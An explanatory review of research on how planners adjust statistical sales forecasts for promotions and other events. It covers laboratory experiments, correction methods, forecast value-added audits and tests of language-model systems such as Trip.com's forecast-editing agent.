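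Companies rarely keep effective records of why they adjust forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69 per cent said that their company recorded the reasons, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three had software with a space for notes, but forecasters used it so irregularly that they could not explain their past adjustments from their notes. In interviews, forecasters at every company except the pharmaceutical one said that promotions were the most important reason for adjusting. Forecasters also mentioned price changes, the weather and stock levels. The researchers could not match these reasons to individual forecasts, so they could not calculate a separate success rate for promotions, or for any other kind of event, from the 12,000 adjustments. None of the companies tried to find out why so many of its adjustments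 had gone in the wrong direction.

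## Laboratory experiments on how people judge an event's effect

Suppose a planner raises a baseline of 800 units to 1,100 for a promotion, and the company sells 1,000. The forecast was 100 too high, but the company can't tell why from its records. The promotion may have added only 200 units, or it may have added 300 in a month when sales happened to be weak. In an experiment, the researcher generates the sales figures and so knows the true effect. If that effect was 250 units, the planner overestimated it by 50, and the other 50 units of error were due to chance. The researcher also controls what information each participant sees, which helps to show why people misjudge an effect.

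### Using the baseline badly

In *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) tested how people use a baseline forecast when promotions disturb a series. Participants saw a graph of past sales, with bars showing the amount spent on promotions. Promotions ran in about half of the periods. Participants forecast one period at a time and saw each outcome before forecasting the next. Some also saw a baseline forecast, which Goodwin and Fildes made by exponential smoothing after removing the effects of past promotions. The series were either flat or had both a trend and a seasonal pattern, with high or low noise and strong or weak promotion effects.

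Participants should have copied the statistical baseline in ordinary periods and added an estimate of the promotion's effect in promotion periods. Instead, they changed the baseline in ordinary periods even though it was highly reliable, and seeing it improved their accuracy there only when the series was complex or noisy. In promotion periods they seemed to ignore the baseline, and it didn't improve their accuracy.

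In *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015), participants apparently looked for the most similar past promotion and based their forecast on total sales in that period. This leads to errors when baseline sales have changed. For example, if a promotion once added 100 units to a baseline of 200, total sales were 300. If the baseline has since grown to 260, the same promotion should bring sales to 360. A forecaster who copies the old total of 300 allows for an effect of only 40. Participants showed no sign of this matching in very noisy series, where past effects were hard to see.

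De Baets (2016), in *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting*, found signs of a different method in a similar task. Sales averaged 300 units without a promotion, and each 10 units of promotional spending added 6 units of sales. When participants had no statistical forecast, the effects they predicted mostly fitted a straight line, as if they had worked out a rule from all the past promotions. They were also more accurate for promotions smaller than any they had seen than for promotions within the range they had seen, which would be surprising if they relied on finding a close match. But they underestimated how much sales rose with spending, adding only about 5 units for each 10 spent, so they judged the effect of a promotion costing 200 to be about 100 units instead of 120.

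### Removing past events from the baseline

Companies often calculate the baseline from data that include past promotions. De Baets and Harvey (2018), in *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, tested whether removing those promotions helps. Their 153 students saw 50 periods of sales, generated in the same way as before. An average promotion added about 75 units to a normal level of 300. If promotions ran in 40 per cent of past periods, a baseline that included them would be about 330. A forecaster would then have to lower it by 30 for a normal period and raise it by 45 for an average promotion. With past promotions removed, the baseline would be about 300 and would need no change for a normal period.

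One group had no baseline, and each of the other two had one kind of baseline. The table shows each group's MAE in units, measured against the best possible forecast so that random noise in sales doesn't count as error.

| Period to forecast | Past periods with a promotion, per cent | No baseline | Past promotions left in | Past promotions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 40 | 33.5 | 30.2 | 30.1 |
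| Normal | 40 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 28.7 |
| Promotion | 10 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 31.1 |
| Normal | 10 | 29.9 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Average | | 33.3 | 28.8 | 28.6 |

Either baseline cut the students' error by about 14 per cent, and removing past promotions made no significant difference. In normal periods, students who had the cleaned baseline missed by 29 units when promotions were frequent and 24 when they were rare. Copying that baseline would have reduced those errors to about 4 and 8 units. De Baets and Harvey suggest that the students saw that the baseline was wrong for promotions and stopped trusting it for normal periods too.

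Even the 14 per cent gain is uncertain, because in three other experiments by De Baets, a baseline with past promotions left in made forecasts slightly worse overall. Each participant in those experiments forecast some series with a baseline and some without, which may have affected how they used the baseline.

In all three groups, forecasts were too low for promotions and too high for normal periods. De Baets and Harvey explain this by *anchoring*, in which people start from a convenient figure and adjust it too little. Here the anchor would be the average of the whole series, including past promotions. When promotions were rarer, this average was closer to normal sales and further from promotional sales. As expected from anchoring, the students' forecasts were then less biased for normal periods and more biased for promotions. Anchoring probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because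 with rare promotions the average was only about 8 units above the normal level, but forecasts for normal periods were 10 units too high.

De Baets and Harvey then gave another 50 students a baseline that already included the true effect of the coming promotion, so the students had almost no reason to change it in any period. Their bias nearly disappeared, but their forecasts were still off by 23 units on average because they kept making changes that scattered them around the right answer.

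People often see patterns in random movements, and they may add variation to make a forecast look like the past data. De Baets and Harvey also mention that people may want to feel ownership of the forecast or stay in practice, or may process information inconsistently. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all of them would produce scatter. The scatter was greater for promotion periods than for normal ones, which suggests that at least some of it came from estimating the promotion's effect.

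### The last promotion and reasons to expect a better one

Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2019), in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, studied how people combine the average effect of past promotions with information about the latest promotion and the plans for the next. They analysed forecasts by 112 students at universities in Britain and Turkey, who had all studied some forecasting. The students acted as forecasters at a company that supplied supermarkets, and learned that its promotions raised sales by 50 per cent on average.

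For each of 12 products, participants saw 24 periods of sales, including one past promotion, a baseline that excluded promotions, and up to four written reasons to expect a better or worse result than usual. One reason was that the company was spending over £1 million on the promotion, double the usual amount. Another was that talks with a celebrity had failed. None of the reasons affected the simulated sales, so the best adjustment was always close to 50 per cent.

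The students' median adjustment was only 30 per cent, and three quarters of their adjustments were 50 per cent or less. Before the experiment, their median guess for a typical supermarket promotion was 50 per cent, so they hadn't started with low expectations.

They gave the last promotion a weight of about 0.28, where 0 would mean ignoring it and 1 would mean fully reflecting any difference in its effect. If the last promotion had raised sales by 80 per cent instead of 20, for example, they forecast about 12 per cent higher sales for the next one. The theory of noisy estimates implies a much smaller weight. True effects were spread evenly between 80 and 120 units, a standard deviation of 11.5, while the noise in sales had a standard deviation of 40 or 80. Even if each product had its own lasting effect, the best weight on one past promotion would have been

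11.5² / (11.5² + 40²) = 0.08

in the quieter series and 0.02 in the noisier ones. The students didn't know these figures, but the graph showed them how much ordinary sales varied.

The written reasons also affected the forecasts. Compared with an even balance, two more reasons for optimism than for pessimism raised forecast sales by about 6 per cent, and two more for pessimism lowered them by about 4 per cent. The students therefore weighed the reasons against each other and, if anything, gave good news slightly more weight, so overreaction to bad news can't explain why their forecasts were so low. Fildes and colleagues attribute the shortfall to anchoring on the baseline. If the baseline is 200 and the last promotion sold 300, a forecaster who settles halfway between them enters 250, an uplift of 25 per cent rather than 50.

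Counting every response to a reason as a mistake is a little harsh. The students had no way to learn that the reasons were worthless, and a real company that doubled its spending might well sell more. Fildes and colleagues acknowledge that some students may also have felt that typing 50 per cent twelve times was too easy to be what the researchers wanted. They argue, however, that the students had no evidence of a celebrity's effect, and that the average might already include promotions with celebrities. Giving heavy weight to a single noisy promotion is a clearer error.

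Fildes and colleagues repeated the task with 30 executives on a management course. Each executive saw either a past promotion or the written reasons, which removed half of the task's distractions. Those who saw a past promotion gave it a weight of 0.68, more than twice the students' figure. Among those who saw reasons, each extra positive reason raised forecast sales by about 3 per cent. Across both groups the median adjustment was 40 per cent and the mean was 49 per cent, so the executives underestimated the effect of promotions much less than the students did. The simpler task or the executives' experience may explain the difference.

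### Adjusting for an event that the model already includes

*The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021) compared a baseline that ignored promotions with one that already allowed for them. The 88 students who completed the experiment knew which baseline they had, and that promotions raised sales by 50 per cent on average. For each product, they saw four past promotions, with comments on why these had succeeded or failed and on how the next one might do. Some comments were pure hype, such as a report that the sales team had told senior managers to expect a huge boost.

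For two of the four groups, Sroginis made some comments useful for predicting the promotional campaign's effect. When a comment about the campaign was positive, the effect was a further 25 per cent larger. The adjustments in the table are percentages of the baseline.

| Baseline | Some comments informative | Students | Average adjustment needed | Average adjustment made | Forecasts changed, per cent | Change in error, per cent |
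|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored promotions | No | 17 | 40 | 16 | 81 | −31 |
| Ignored promotions | Yes | 26 | 60 | 29 | 82 | −47 |
| Included promotions | No | 24 | 0 | 1 | 70 | +25 |
| Included promotions | Yes | 21 | 0 | 3 | 83 | +8 |

When the baseline did not include promotions, the students made less than half of the adjustment needed but still improved the forecasts substantially. When it did include them, the correct adjustment was zero, but the students still changed most of the forecasts. Their increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the average adjustment was close to zero. The changes raised the error by 25 per cent in one group and by 8 per cent in the other, though the 8 per cent increase was too small to rule out chance.

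Sroginis found that the students relied mainly on the model's figures but also reacted to over-optimistic comments about the next promotion. Comments on past promotions had no detectable influence, although they could have helped students judge whether an unusually good or bad result was likely to recur. This suggests that a vivid claim about a coming event influences people more than an explanation of a past one.

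People can also build an event into the model by choosing which variables to include. Sroginis studied this in the records of a British retailer, where nobody knew the true effects. The planners could identify important events, but they added variables inconsistently and too often. In an experiment by Petropoulos (2018), almost 700 participants either chose a forecasting model or judged whether a series had a trend or seasonal pattern, but they didn't choose event variables. So neither study measures how well people select these variables when the right answer is known.

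The size of the underestimate varied a lot between these experiments. In De Baets's tasks, people entered a forecast on a graph that showed several past promotions and their sizes, and on average underestimated the effect by at most about a fifth. Fildes and colleagues' students underestimated it by about 40 per cent, and Sroginis's students who had a baseline without promotions underestimated it by 50 to 60 per cent. These students had to enter an adjustment to a baseline, which may have made the baseline a stronger anchor. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

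### How long people expect an effect to last

Experiments that measure how fast people expect an event's effect to fade seem to be very rare. De Baets and Harvey, Fildes and colleagues, and Sroginis all designed promotions that affected sales in one period only, so their experiments could not measure this. The gap is serious because the total effect depends heavily on the decay rate.

Research on series without events provides some indirect evidence. Fildes and colleagues cite studies in which people forecast a series with no trend by taking a weighted average of its latest value and its long-run mean. People also tend to see a link between successive values when there is none. Suppose sales normally average 300 but have just reached 400, and a forecaster gives the latest figure a weight of 0.3. The forecast is 330. If the jump was a pulse, sales should return to 300 and the forecast is 30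 units too high. If 80 per cent of the effect survives into the next period, sales should be 380 and the forecast is 50 units too low.

A forecaster who used about the same weight every time would therefore overestimate how long brief effects last and underestimate how long persistent ones last. But people may change the weight when they know what caused the jump. Someone who knows that a one-week promotion has ended has good reason to ignore the latest figure, as the household-goods managers apparently did when they lowered their forecasts after promotions.

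De Baets cites research showing that people underestimate how steeply a noisy trend will continue, apparently because they anchor on the last value. They might likewise underestimate how much the effect of a new tax will grow if it builds up gradually.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test of how well people judge decay rates by showing them several past events with a known rate and asking them to forecast each period after a new event. If someone's forecasts implied effects of 100, 60 and 36 units, their judged decay rate would be 0.6. The researchers could then compare that rate with the true one, separately from any error in the forecast size of the initial effect.

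### Students and working planners

Some of these errors closely match those in company records. The manufacturers in the four-company study changed most of their forecasts, as Sroginis's students did. The grocery planners who adjusted for weather and discounts that their system had already included made the same mistake as the students who adjusted the promotional model. Companies also rely heavily on the last event. According to Fildes and colleagues, the most common way to forecast a promotion's effect is to repeat the sales increase from the previous one.

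Most of the laboratory participants underestimated the effect of promotions, whereas planners at work often raise forecasts too far. Pressure at work is a likely reason for the difference, but it is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Fildes and colleagues promised some of their students a small voucher if a promotion raised sales by more than 50 per cent, hoping to make them optimistic. This had no effect on the students' forecasts, but the researchers point out that a voucher is a weak substitute for wanting to please the boss.

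Fahimnia and colleagues ran an experiment on product availability targets with 313 participants, more than 85 per cent of whom were experienced forecasters. When the target was high, participants overestimated demand, especially during promotions. So people don't always underestimate the effect of promotions, and concern about running out of stock may outweigh their tendency to stay close to the baseline.

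The simplicity of the tasks is probably a bigger problem than the use of students. The executives were influenced by the same information as the students, and De Baets cites a study in which experts were more overconfident than novices. But participants knew exactly when each promotion would run and had either past examples or an average effect to work from. In *Incorporating External Factors into Time Series Forecasts*, De Baets and Harvey (2023) emphasise that external events are not all alike. A forecaster facing a first strike or an unfamiliar tax may have no average to work from, and these experiments don't show how large an effect people would then expect.

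## Trials of procedures meant to improve adjustments

If planners tend to raise forecasts too much, their company can scale the increases down before using them. It can also show planners the effects of similar past events, restrict the changes they may make, or check afterwards which changes helped. Most of these procedures correct the size of adjustments or reduce their number, and very few help planners judge how fast an event's effect will fade.

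### Averaging and statistical correction

The simplest remedy comes from Blattberg and Hoch, who studied five companies and in 1990 recommended giving the model's forecast and the manager's forecast equal weight. They had in mind managers who forecast independently of the model. A planner who adjusts a baseline has already seen it, so equal weights simply halve the adjustment:

(baseline + adjusted forecast) / 2 = baseline + 0.5 × adjustment

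If a planner raises a forecast from 800 to 1,100, the company uses 950, halfway between the two. Noisy adjustments should get a weight below 1, and halving them is a crude way to do this. It will make forecasts less accurate if planners already change them too little.

A company with enough records can estimate the weight instead. Fildes and colleagues did this for the three manufacturers and the retailer in the four-company study, using the regression

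sales = b × baseline + w × adjustment + error

They estimated b and w separately for raised and lowered forecasts, using roughly the first 80 per cent of each company's records. For the manufacturers' raised forecasts, b was 0.987 and w was the 0.45 already mentioned, so a forecast raised from 800 to 1,100 is corrected to 925. For the retailer's raised forecasts, b was 0.864 and w was 0.272, so the same forecast is corrected to 773. This is below the baseline of 800 because the regression scales down the baseline as well as the adjustment.

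The next table shows how accurate the corrections were on the remaining records. Each cell gives the MAPE, with the median percentage error in brackets. The last two columns show the results of testing restrictions on planners.

| Forecasts | Baseline | Adjusted | Average of the two | Regression | Smaller half of adjustments removed | Half of wrong-direction adjustments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
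| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3 (21.0) | 42.5 (21.7) | 38.1 (18.1) | 32.9 (18.9) | 45.1 (20.0) | 35.0 (18.0) |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6 (19.2) | 29.8 (18.3) | 49.3 (16.9) | 28.6 (18.4) | 36.0 (18.4) | 28.6 (17.0) |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3 (26.1) | 47.7 (41.8) | 38.5 (31.1) | 27.4 (21.1) | 47.3 (35.6) | 40.0 (32.9) |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2 (28.0) | 23.6 (19.4) | 27.8 (23.2) | 18.9 (11.8) | 27.0 (21.3) | 21.7 (18.0) |

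By MAPE, the regression was the best method or within one percentage point of the best in every row. For the manufacturers' raised forecasts, it only reduced the MAPE to about the baseline's level. MAPE also favours low forecasts, so it makes any method that shrinks increases look better. But the median error fell too, from 21.7 to 18.9 per cent, which was below the baseline's.

Averaging improved the raised forecasts but mostly made the lowered ones worse, because the manufacturers' planners had already cut those by about the right amount. The MAPE of 49.3 looks too high, because the error of an average of two forecasts can't exceed the average of their errors, which is 41.2 here. The three figures therefore can't all describe the same cases. Fildes and colleagues left out the most extreme errors, and may have left out different cases for different methods.

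Davydenko and colleagues let the correction depend on the size of the adjustment. They divided each adjustment and each forecast error by the baseline's MAE for that product, so that slow and fast sellers could share one curve. In one version of the curve, the share of an adjustment to remove is

b·Aᵍ / (1 + b·Aᵍ)

where A is the scaled size of the adjustment, and b and g come from past records. With b = 0.25 and g = 1, for example, the company would remove 20 per cent of an adjustment as large as the baseline's usual error, half of one four times as large, and three quarters of one twelve times as large.

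They fitted such curves to about 80 per cent of the records of a consumer goods company and tested them on the rest. The planners' own adjustments had reduced the average relative MAE by 7 per cent compared with the baseline, and the corrected adjustments reduced it by about 16 per cent. A straight line fitted to the company's data would have been very close to Blattberg and Hoch's equal weighting, so simply halving the adjustments might have achieved much of this gain. In their 2025 analysis of pooled company records, Fildes and colleagues also found that a debiasing procedure improved adjusted forecasts.

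These corrections do not fix errors in the decay rate, because multiplying every period's adjustment by the same weight leaves that rate unchanged. Suppose a planner assumes that 80 per cent of an effect survives each period and enters adjustments of 40, 32 and 25.6 units. If only 60 per cent survives, the true effect is 40, 24 and 14.4 units, and the right weights are 1, 0.75 and 0.56. The two sets of tests covered forecasts one period ahead. A company could estimate a separate weight for each horizon, but it would need records of adjustments made several periods ahead.

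A single weight also applies to every adjustment, whatever the reason for it. If most of a company's increases are hopeful guesses about promotions, a weight of 0.45 will wrongly cut a well-founded increase made because a competitor's factory has burned down. Fildes and colleagues also warn that planners may respond to the rule by putting in less effort or by distorting their figures to pre-empt the correction. For example, a planner who wants to add 100 units and knows that the weight is 0.45 can enter an increase of 222.

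### Restricting small or unexplained changes

Small adjustments go in the wrong direction more often than large ones, so Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on them by cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments. The ban lowered the median error of raised forecasts but increased the manufacturers' MAPE, and it made lowered forecasts less accurate at both the manufacturers and the retailer (see table). Many small cuts had been in the right direction, and the ban left in place the large, mistaken increases that caused most of the damage. Its main benefit would be to save planners' time.

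Cancelling half of the wrong-direction adjustments necessarily improved accuracy everywhere, and it took 7.5 percentage points off the MAPE for forecasts that the manufacturers had raised. No company could do this in practice, since it requires knowing the outcome, but the results show roughly how much accuracy would improve with better information.

Requiring planners to give a written reason for an adjustment is milder than a ban. Drawing on work that Goodwin published in 2000, Fildes and colleagues suggest having planners choose a reason from a standard list, which might deter small changes based on unreliable information. Like a ban, this mainly affects the number of adjustments. The larger benefit may come later, when the company can use the recorded reasons to estimate separate weights for different kinds of adjustment, such as those for promotions and those for strikes.

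### Help from past events and from other people

A planner who relies on memory may think only of the most recent or most striking promotion. Support software can retrieve several similar past promotions and help the planner adapt their effects to the new case. For example, if three promotions at 20 per cent off sold an extra 400, 500 and 600 packs, a planner forecasting sales for one at 30 per cent off can start from the average of 500 and judge only how much the deeper discount will add.

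Lee and colleagues tested this kind of support in an experiment, which Fildes and colleagues cite as evidence that formal use of past cases would improve planners' judgement. Yet the companies that Fildes and colleagues observed treated each event as unique and did not compile their evidence so that planners could learn from earlier cases. Support based on past cases mainly improves estimates of an effect's size. It could also help planners estimate how the effect decays if the software showed each past effect week by week, say 300, 150 and 50 packs, instead of only the total.

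Software can also include the event's estimated effect in the baseline forecast. In De Baets and Harvey's laboratory test, such a baseline nearly removed the students' bias. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, a 2020 comparison by De Baets and Harvey found that it also reduced random error by 20 per cent. But these were the best possible baselines, which no company has.

For rare events, forecasters have to rely on people's knowledge to find similar cases. Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events*, compared several ways of using experts. With structured analogies, experts list past cases and rate how similar they are, and the forecast is based on the outcomes of those cases. This method was 8.4 per cent more accurate than unaided judgement. The Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts after seeing the group's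 answers, improved accuracy by 27 per cent, and letting experts discuss the problem improved it by 54 per cent.

These results don't transfer easily to sales planning. The experts were forecasting the impact of unusual events, while planners adjust a baseline forecast in a company where budgets and targets are at stake. The four companies agreed on their forecasts in meetings and still raised many of them too much. Having several people estimate the effect separately might avoid some of that pressure. In the practitioners' journal Foresight, Nigel Harvey advises using more than one person's estimate of the adjustment and keeping records that show whether past adjustments were too large or too small.

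### Judging the parts of an event separately

Planners can also split an event into parts, judge each one and add them up. For a promotion, a planner might enter +350 packs for the discount, +50 for a shop display and −100 for sales lost to a rival's offer, which gives a total adjustment of +300. Fildes and colleagues argue that handling each source of information separately makes planners less likely to count something twice or leave it out.

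Sroginis tested software that helped participants break the information down, in an experiment similar to the one in which students saw a mixture of useful comments and hype. Participants forecast better with this help. They also made fewer and smaller adjustments with every kind of baseline tested, which is appropriate when the baseline already includes the promotion. When it doesn't, smaller adjustments could be a drawback, since the students in her earlier experiment had made less than half the adjustment needed.

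In a case study by Vössing and colleagues (2022), which Feddersen and Cleophas describe, managers made better adjustments when the software listed the factors behind each forecast. This suggests that planners may benefit just from knowing what the model includes.

Marmier and Cheikhrouhou (2010) addressed the duration of an effect more directly. Their procedure guides forecasters through four types of event factor, which are roughly a temporary effect ("transient"), sales that move from one period to another ("transferred impact"), a level shift ("quantum jump") and a change in the rate of growth ("trend change"). To choose between them, a planner must at least decide whether the effect will end and whether later sales will offset it, questions the planner could ignore when entering a figure for one month.

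According to Feddersen and Cleophas, the procedure produced significantly more accurate forecasts than unaided adjustments or statistical forecasts in two case studies. This is the best evidence for any remedy that deals with the shape of an effect, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing a shape and how much from following a structured routine. A planner who chooses "transient" must also still decide whether the effect will last two weeks or ten.

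### Merchants who could overrule the system

Most trials measure forecast errors, but companies care more about profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could overrule a data-driven tool when deciding which products to withdraw. Their changes reduced profit by 5.77 per cent overall, increasing it on products in the growth stage but reducing it on mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that a growing product has a short and unrepresentative sales history, so the merchant's knowledge adds more.

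*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports a later experiment at a spare parts chain. Merchants changed the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still set the stock levels. Their changes raised profit by 4.92 per cent compared with full automation. The two experiments' results may differ because these merchants changed an input rather than the final decision, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

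Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele break down the later results of the experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, in their *Web Appendix to Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts, scaled by the number of stores. High-margin products are the half that earned the most gross margin in the previous year.

| Products | Number | Error, automatic forecasts | Error, merchants could adjust |
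|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 521 | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 16,955 | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High-margin | 8,742 | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low-margin | 8,734 | 2.18 | 2.69 |

Merchants greatly improved the forecasts for growing products and made almost no difference to those for established ones. They also improved the forecasts for high-margin products. Error increased for low-margin products, but that could easily be chance. About two thirds of the total profit gain came from the tenth of products with the highest gross margins. The top three tenths gained slightly more than all the products combined, because adjustments lost money on some of the others. A company might therefore do better to limit which products merchants can adjust than to ban small changes.

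Kesavan and colleagues also work out when adjustments make forecast errors less variable. If ε is the baseline's error (forecast minus demand) and η is the adjustment, the variance of the error changes by

var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η)

The first term is the variation that the adjustments add. The covariance must be negative enough to outweigh it, which requires merchants to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment the change was 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,770, so the merchants' knowledge more than offset the variation their adjustments added.

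From the same figures, the best weight on the merchants' adjustments is 2,065 / 2,361 = 0.87. It would have reduced the variance by about 1,810, only slightly more than the merchants achieved unaided. Halving every adjustment, as equal weights do, would have reduced it by only about 1,470, losing a sixth of the benefit. Equal weights would have helped with the British manufacturers' increases but not here, so a company should check its own records before adopting them.

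### Value-added audits

Many companies check their records with a table of forecast value added. For every product and period, the analyst collects the actual sales and the forecast at each stage of the process. The analyst then adds a naive forecast, which usually repeats the last observed value, and calculates the average error at each stage. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, gives this example:

| Stage | MAPE | Gain over naive forecast | Gain over statistical forecast |
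|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50 | | |
| Statistical forecast | 40 | 10 | |
| Final forecast, after managers' changes | 42 | 8 | −2 |

The software's forecast is 10 points better than the naive one, and the managers' changes then lose 2 of those points. A company that compared only the final forecast with the naive one would see an 8-point gain and might be satisfied. Gilliland reports a similar result at the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, where the statistical forecast gained 5 points and managers' changes lost 2. Analysts there also plotted the results for individual products, since an average can hide many large gains and losses.

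An audit usually reduces the number of adjustments by showing managers which steps to drop. The mattress company Tempur-Pedic, for example, stopped making its salespeople adjust every forecast and challenged them to beat the computer's forecasts instead. Gilliland says this reduced frivolous changes, but gives no figure for accuracy. An audit doesn't tell planners how large an adjustment should be or how fast it should fade.

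Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, objects that a more accurate forecast does not always make a company more money. Suppose a shop orders exactly what it forecasts, each unsold unit costs £1 and each missed sale costs £5. Demand is 110. A baseline of 104 is 6 units too low and costs £30, while an adjusted forecast of 118 is 8 units too high and costs £8. The audit would show that the adjustment made the forecast less accurate, even though it saved £22. In other cases, accuracy makes no difference. Lokad's *Show me the money* describes forecasts of 50 and 55 units that lead to the same order of 50 because of supply constraints.

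Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, which sells supply chain optimisation and promotes planning based on financial returns, so Lokad benefits if companies stop trusting these audits. The audits' defenders also have interests. Gilliland was a marketing manager for forecasting software at SAS when he wrote his guide. Jeff Baker, who defended the audits in a debate with Lokad's founder, teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and runs a supply chain firm.

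The objection about money is partly sound. In the spare parts experiment, profit rose more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although the merchants had no clear effect on accuracy in either group. But accuracy was still relevant, since growing and high-margin products gained in both accuracy and profit. Gilliland had also accepted part of the objection. In a passage that Doherty quotes, he asks whether a one-point improvement justifies hiring an analyst to review every forecast. *20 Years of FVA* (Gilliland, 2023) describes the audit's purpose as finding wasted effort. A company that knows its costs could build the same table in pounds. *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added* (de Kok, 2023) proposes changing both the formula and the error measure.

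Doherty also argues that a successful adjustment may only have been lucky. For example, a salesperson might raise a forecast because of a new slogan, and sales might then rise because of the weather. The adjustment would count as a success in the audit, which compares only figures and not the reasons behind them. In response, Gilliland recommends collecting results over a longer period and checking that any difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If a planner's adjustments beat the baseline over several hundred forecasts, luck is an unlikely explanation, even if some of the stated reasons were wrong.

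How long a trial must run depends on how much the results vary. Suppose managers' changes reduce accuracy by 2 points on average, and the gain or loss on a single forecast has a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error is 3 points, so the loss could easily be chance. Weekly forecasts for 100 products over a year would bring it down to 0.4 points if all 5,200 were independent. But one hot week affects many products at once. If the average gain varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error over 52 weeks is about 1.4 points, and the loss could still be chance.

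The problem is much worse for rare events. A company that has recorded its reasons for adjusting forecasts can build a separate table for strikes, but it may have only five. With the same standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is then about 13. Even if planners improved those forecasts by 20 points on average, the company could not tell from the audit whether the improvement came from skill or luck.

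## Tests of language models that adjust forecasts

Planners learn about many events from text that language models can process directly, such as campaign plans, government notices and news reports. Several companies and universities have built systems in which a language model does most or all of the analyst's task. It finds the events in the forecast period, checks whether the baseline already allows for them, looks up similar past events, proposes the dates, direction and size of an adjustment, and then changes the forecast. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), cautions that giving a system more freedom to search and revise is not in itself evidence of better forecasts.

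### Editing a baseline at Trip.com

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* describes one such system in detail. The travel company Trip.com built it to adjust forecasts of daily ticket sales. The baseline comes from TimesFM, a *foundation model*, which means that its developers trained it on many different series so that it could forecast new ones without further fitting. The language model then works on a table that holds the date, actual sales, the baseline and the final forecast. It can change only the final forecast, and only in four ways:

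- copy the baseline into the final column
- multiply, add to or cap the figures over a range of dates
- replace the figures on particular dates
- apply a list of changes prepared earlier

The software rejects any edit to past sales or to the baseline, so an analyst can always compare the forecast before and after adjustment.

Before editing the forecast, the language model uses tools to look up holidays, past sales and notes on earlier adjustments. It must record the event, the dates, the direction and size of the effect, the supporting evidence and a confidence score. The score should be 0.9 if two strong pieces of evidence agree and 0.3 if the only basis is a user's instruction. Under the system's instructions, the model must also skip any event that the baseline already captures, which should prevent double counting.

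For New Year 2026, the system based the size of its adjustment on a single past holiday. On the chosen route, sales were 807.6 on 1 January 2025 and 1,336.5 the next day, an ordinary working day. (Trip.com rescaled the data, so the units are arbitrary.) The ratio is about 0.60, so the system multiplied the baselines for 1 and 2 January 2026 by that amount, which lowered the 1 January baseline from 1,012.5 to 607.5.

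### The Spring Festival test

Trip.com tested the system on one domestic air route in China, where sales drop sharply during Spring Festival, the lunar new year holiday. The forecasts covered the 23 days from 1 February 2026, the last nine of which were the holiday. The comparison included Prophet, a standard forecasting program, which had holiday information, while TimesFM had only past sales.

| Forecast | MAE, 23 days | MAPE, 23 days | MAE, holiday | MAPE, holiday |
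|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM baseline | 530 | 131.1 | 857 | 262.8 |
| Prophet | 342 | 82.7 | 507 | 156.0 |
| Baseline adjusted by the language model | 119 | 22.3 | 102 | 32.8 |

The system replaced the baseline forecast for the holiday and the six days before it with sales from the matching days in 2025. The adjusted forecast therefore reflected both the size and the shape of the holiday effect, including the gradual recovery towards the end. The method was sensible but took little judgement, and a short program that copied the previous year's sales by lunar date would probably have done almost as well. The test did not include such a program for comparison, or human planners, who would have been very unlikely to overlook Spring Festival.

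A longer test covered 126 days from the end of 2025, including four holidays, and the system had the lowest error on all four. At New Year, for example, its MAPE was 4.7 per cent, compared with 38.7 for Prophet. Yet over the whole period its MAE was 186, slightly worse than Prophet's 183. The language model corrected the baseline's holiday forecasts but left its other errors in place. The published averages imply that on the 106 ordinary days the MAE was about 205 for the system, 204 for TimesFM and 153 for Prophet.

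### Remembering how adjustments turned out

Once actual sales are known, the Trip.com system compares them with the baseline and the adjusted forecast and stores a note in memory. If an adjustment made the forecast worse, the note includes guidance for handling similar future events. The company tested this memory on three ordinary weeks in January 2026. In the second week, the MAE was 176 with the memory and 172 without it. In the third week, it was 60 with the memory and 93 without it.

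By the third week, the notes recorded that sales had exceeded the baseline by 2.5 per cent in the first week and 18.1 per cent in the second. Raising the next forecast because the baseline has been too low is an ordinary intercept correction. The test therefore doesn't show whether the memory helps the system judge the size of an event's effect.

*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses a more selective memory. Its language model gives each outside influence, such as a promotion or the weather, one of five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive. It then turns these labels into a numerical adjustment, guided by past cases with the same labels. Once the outcome is known, the model receives the baseline's error and proposes four alternative sets of labels. The system calculates the adjustment each set would have produced and stores the best set only if it would have improved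 on the baseline.

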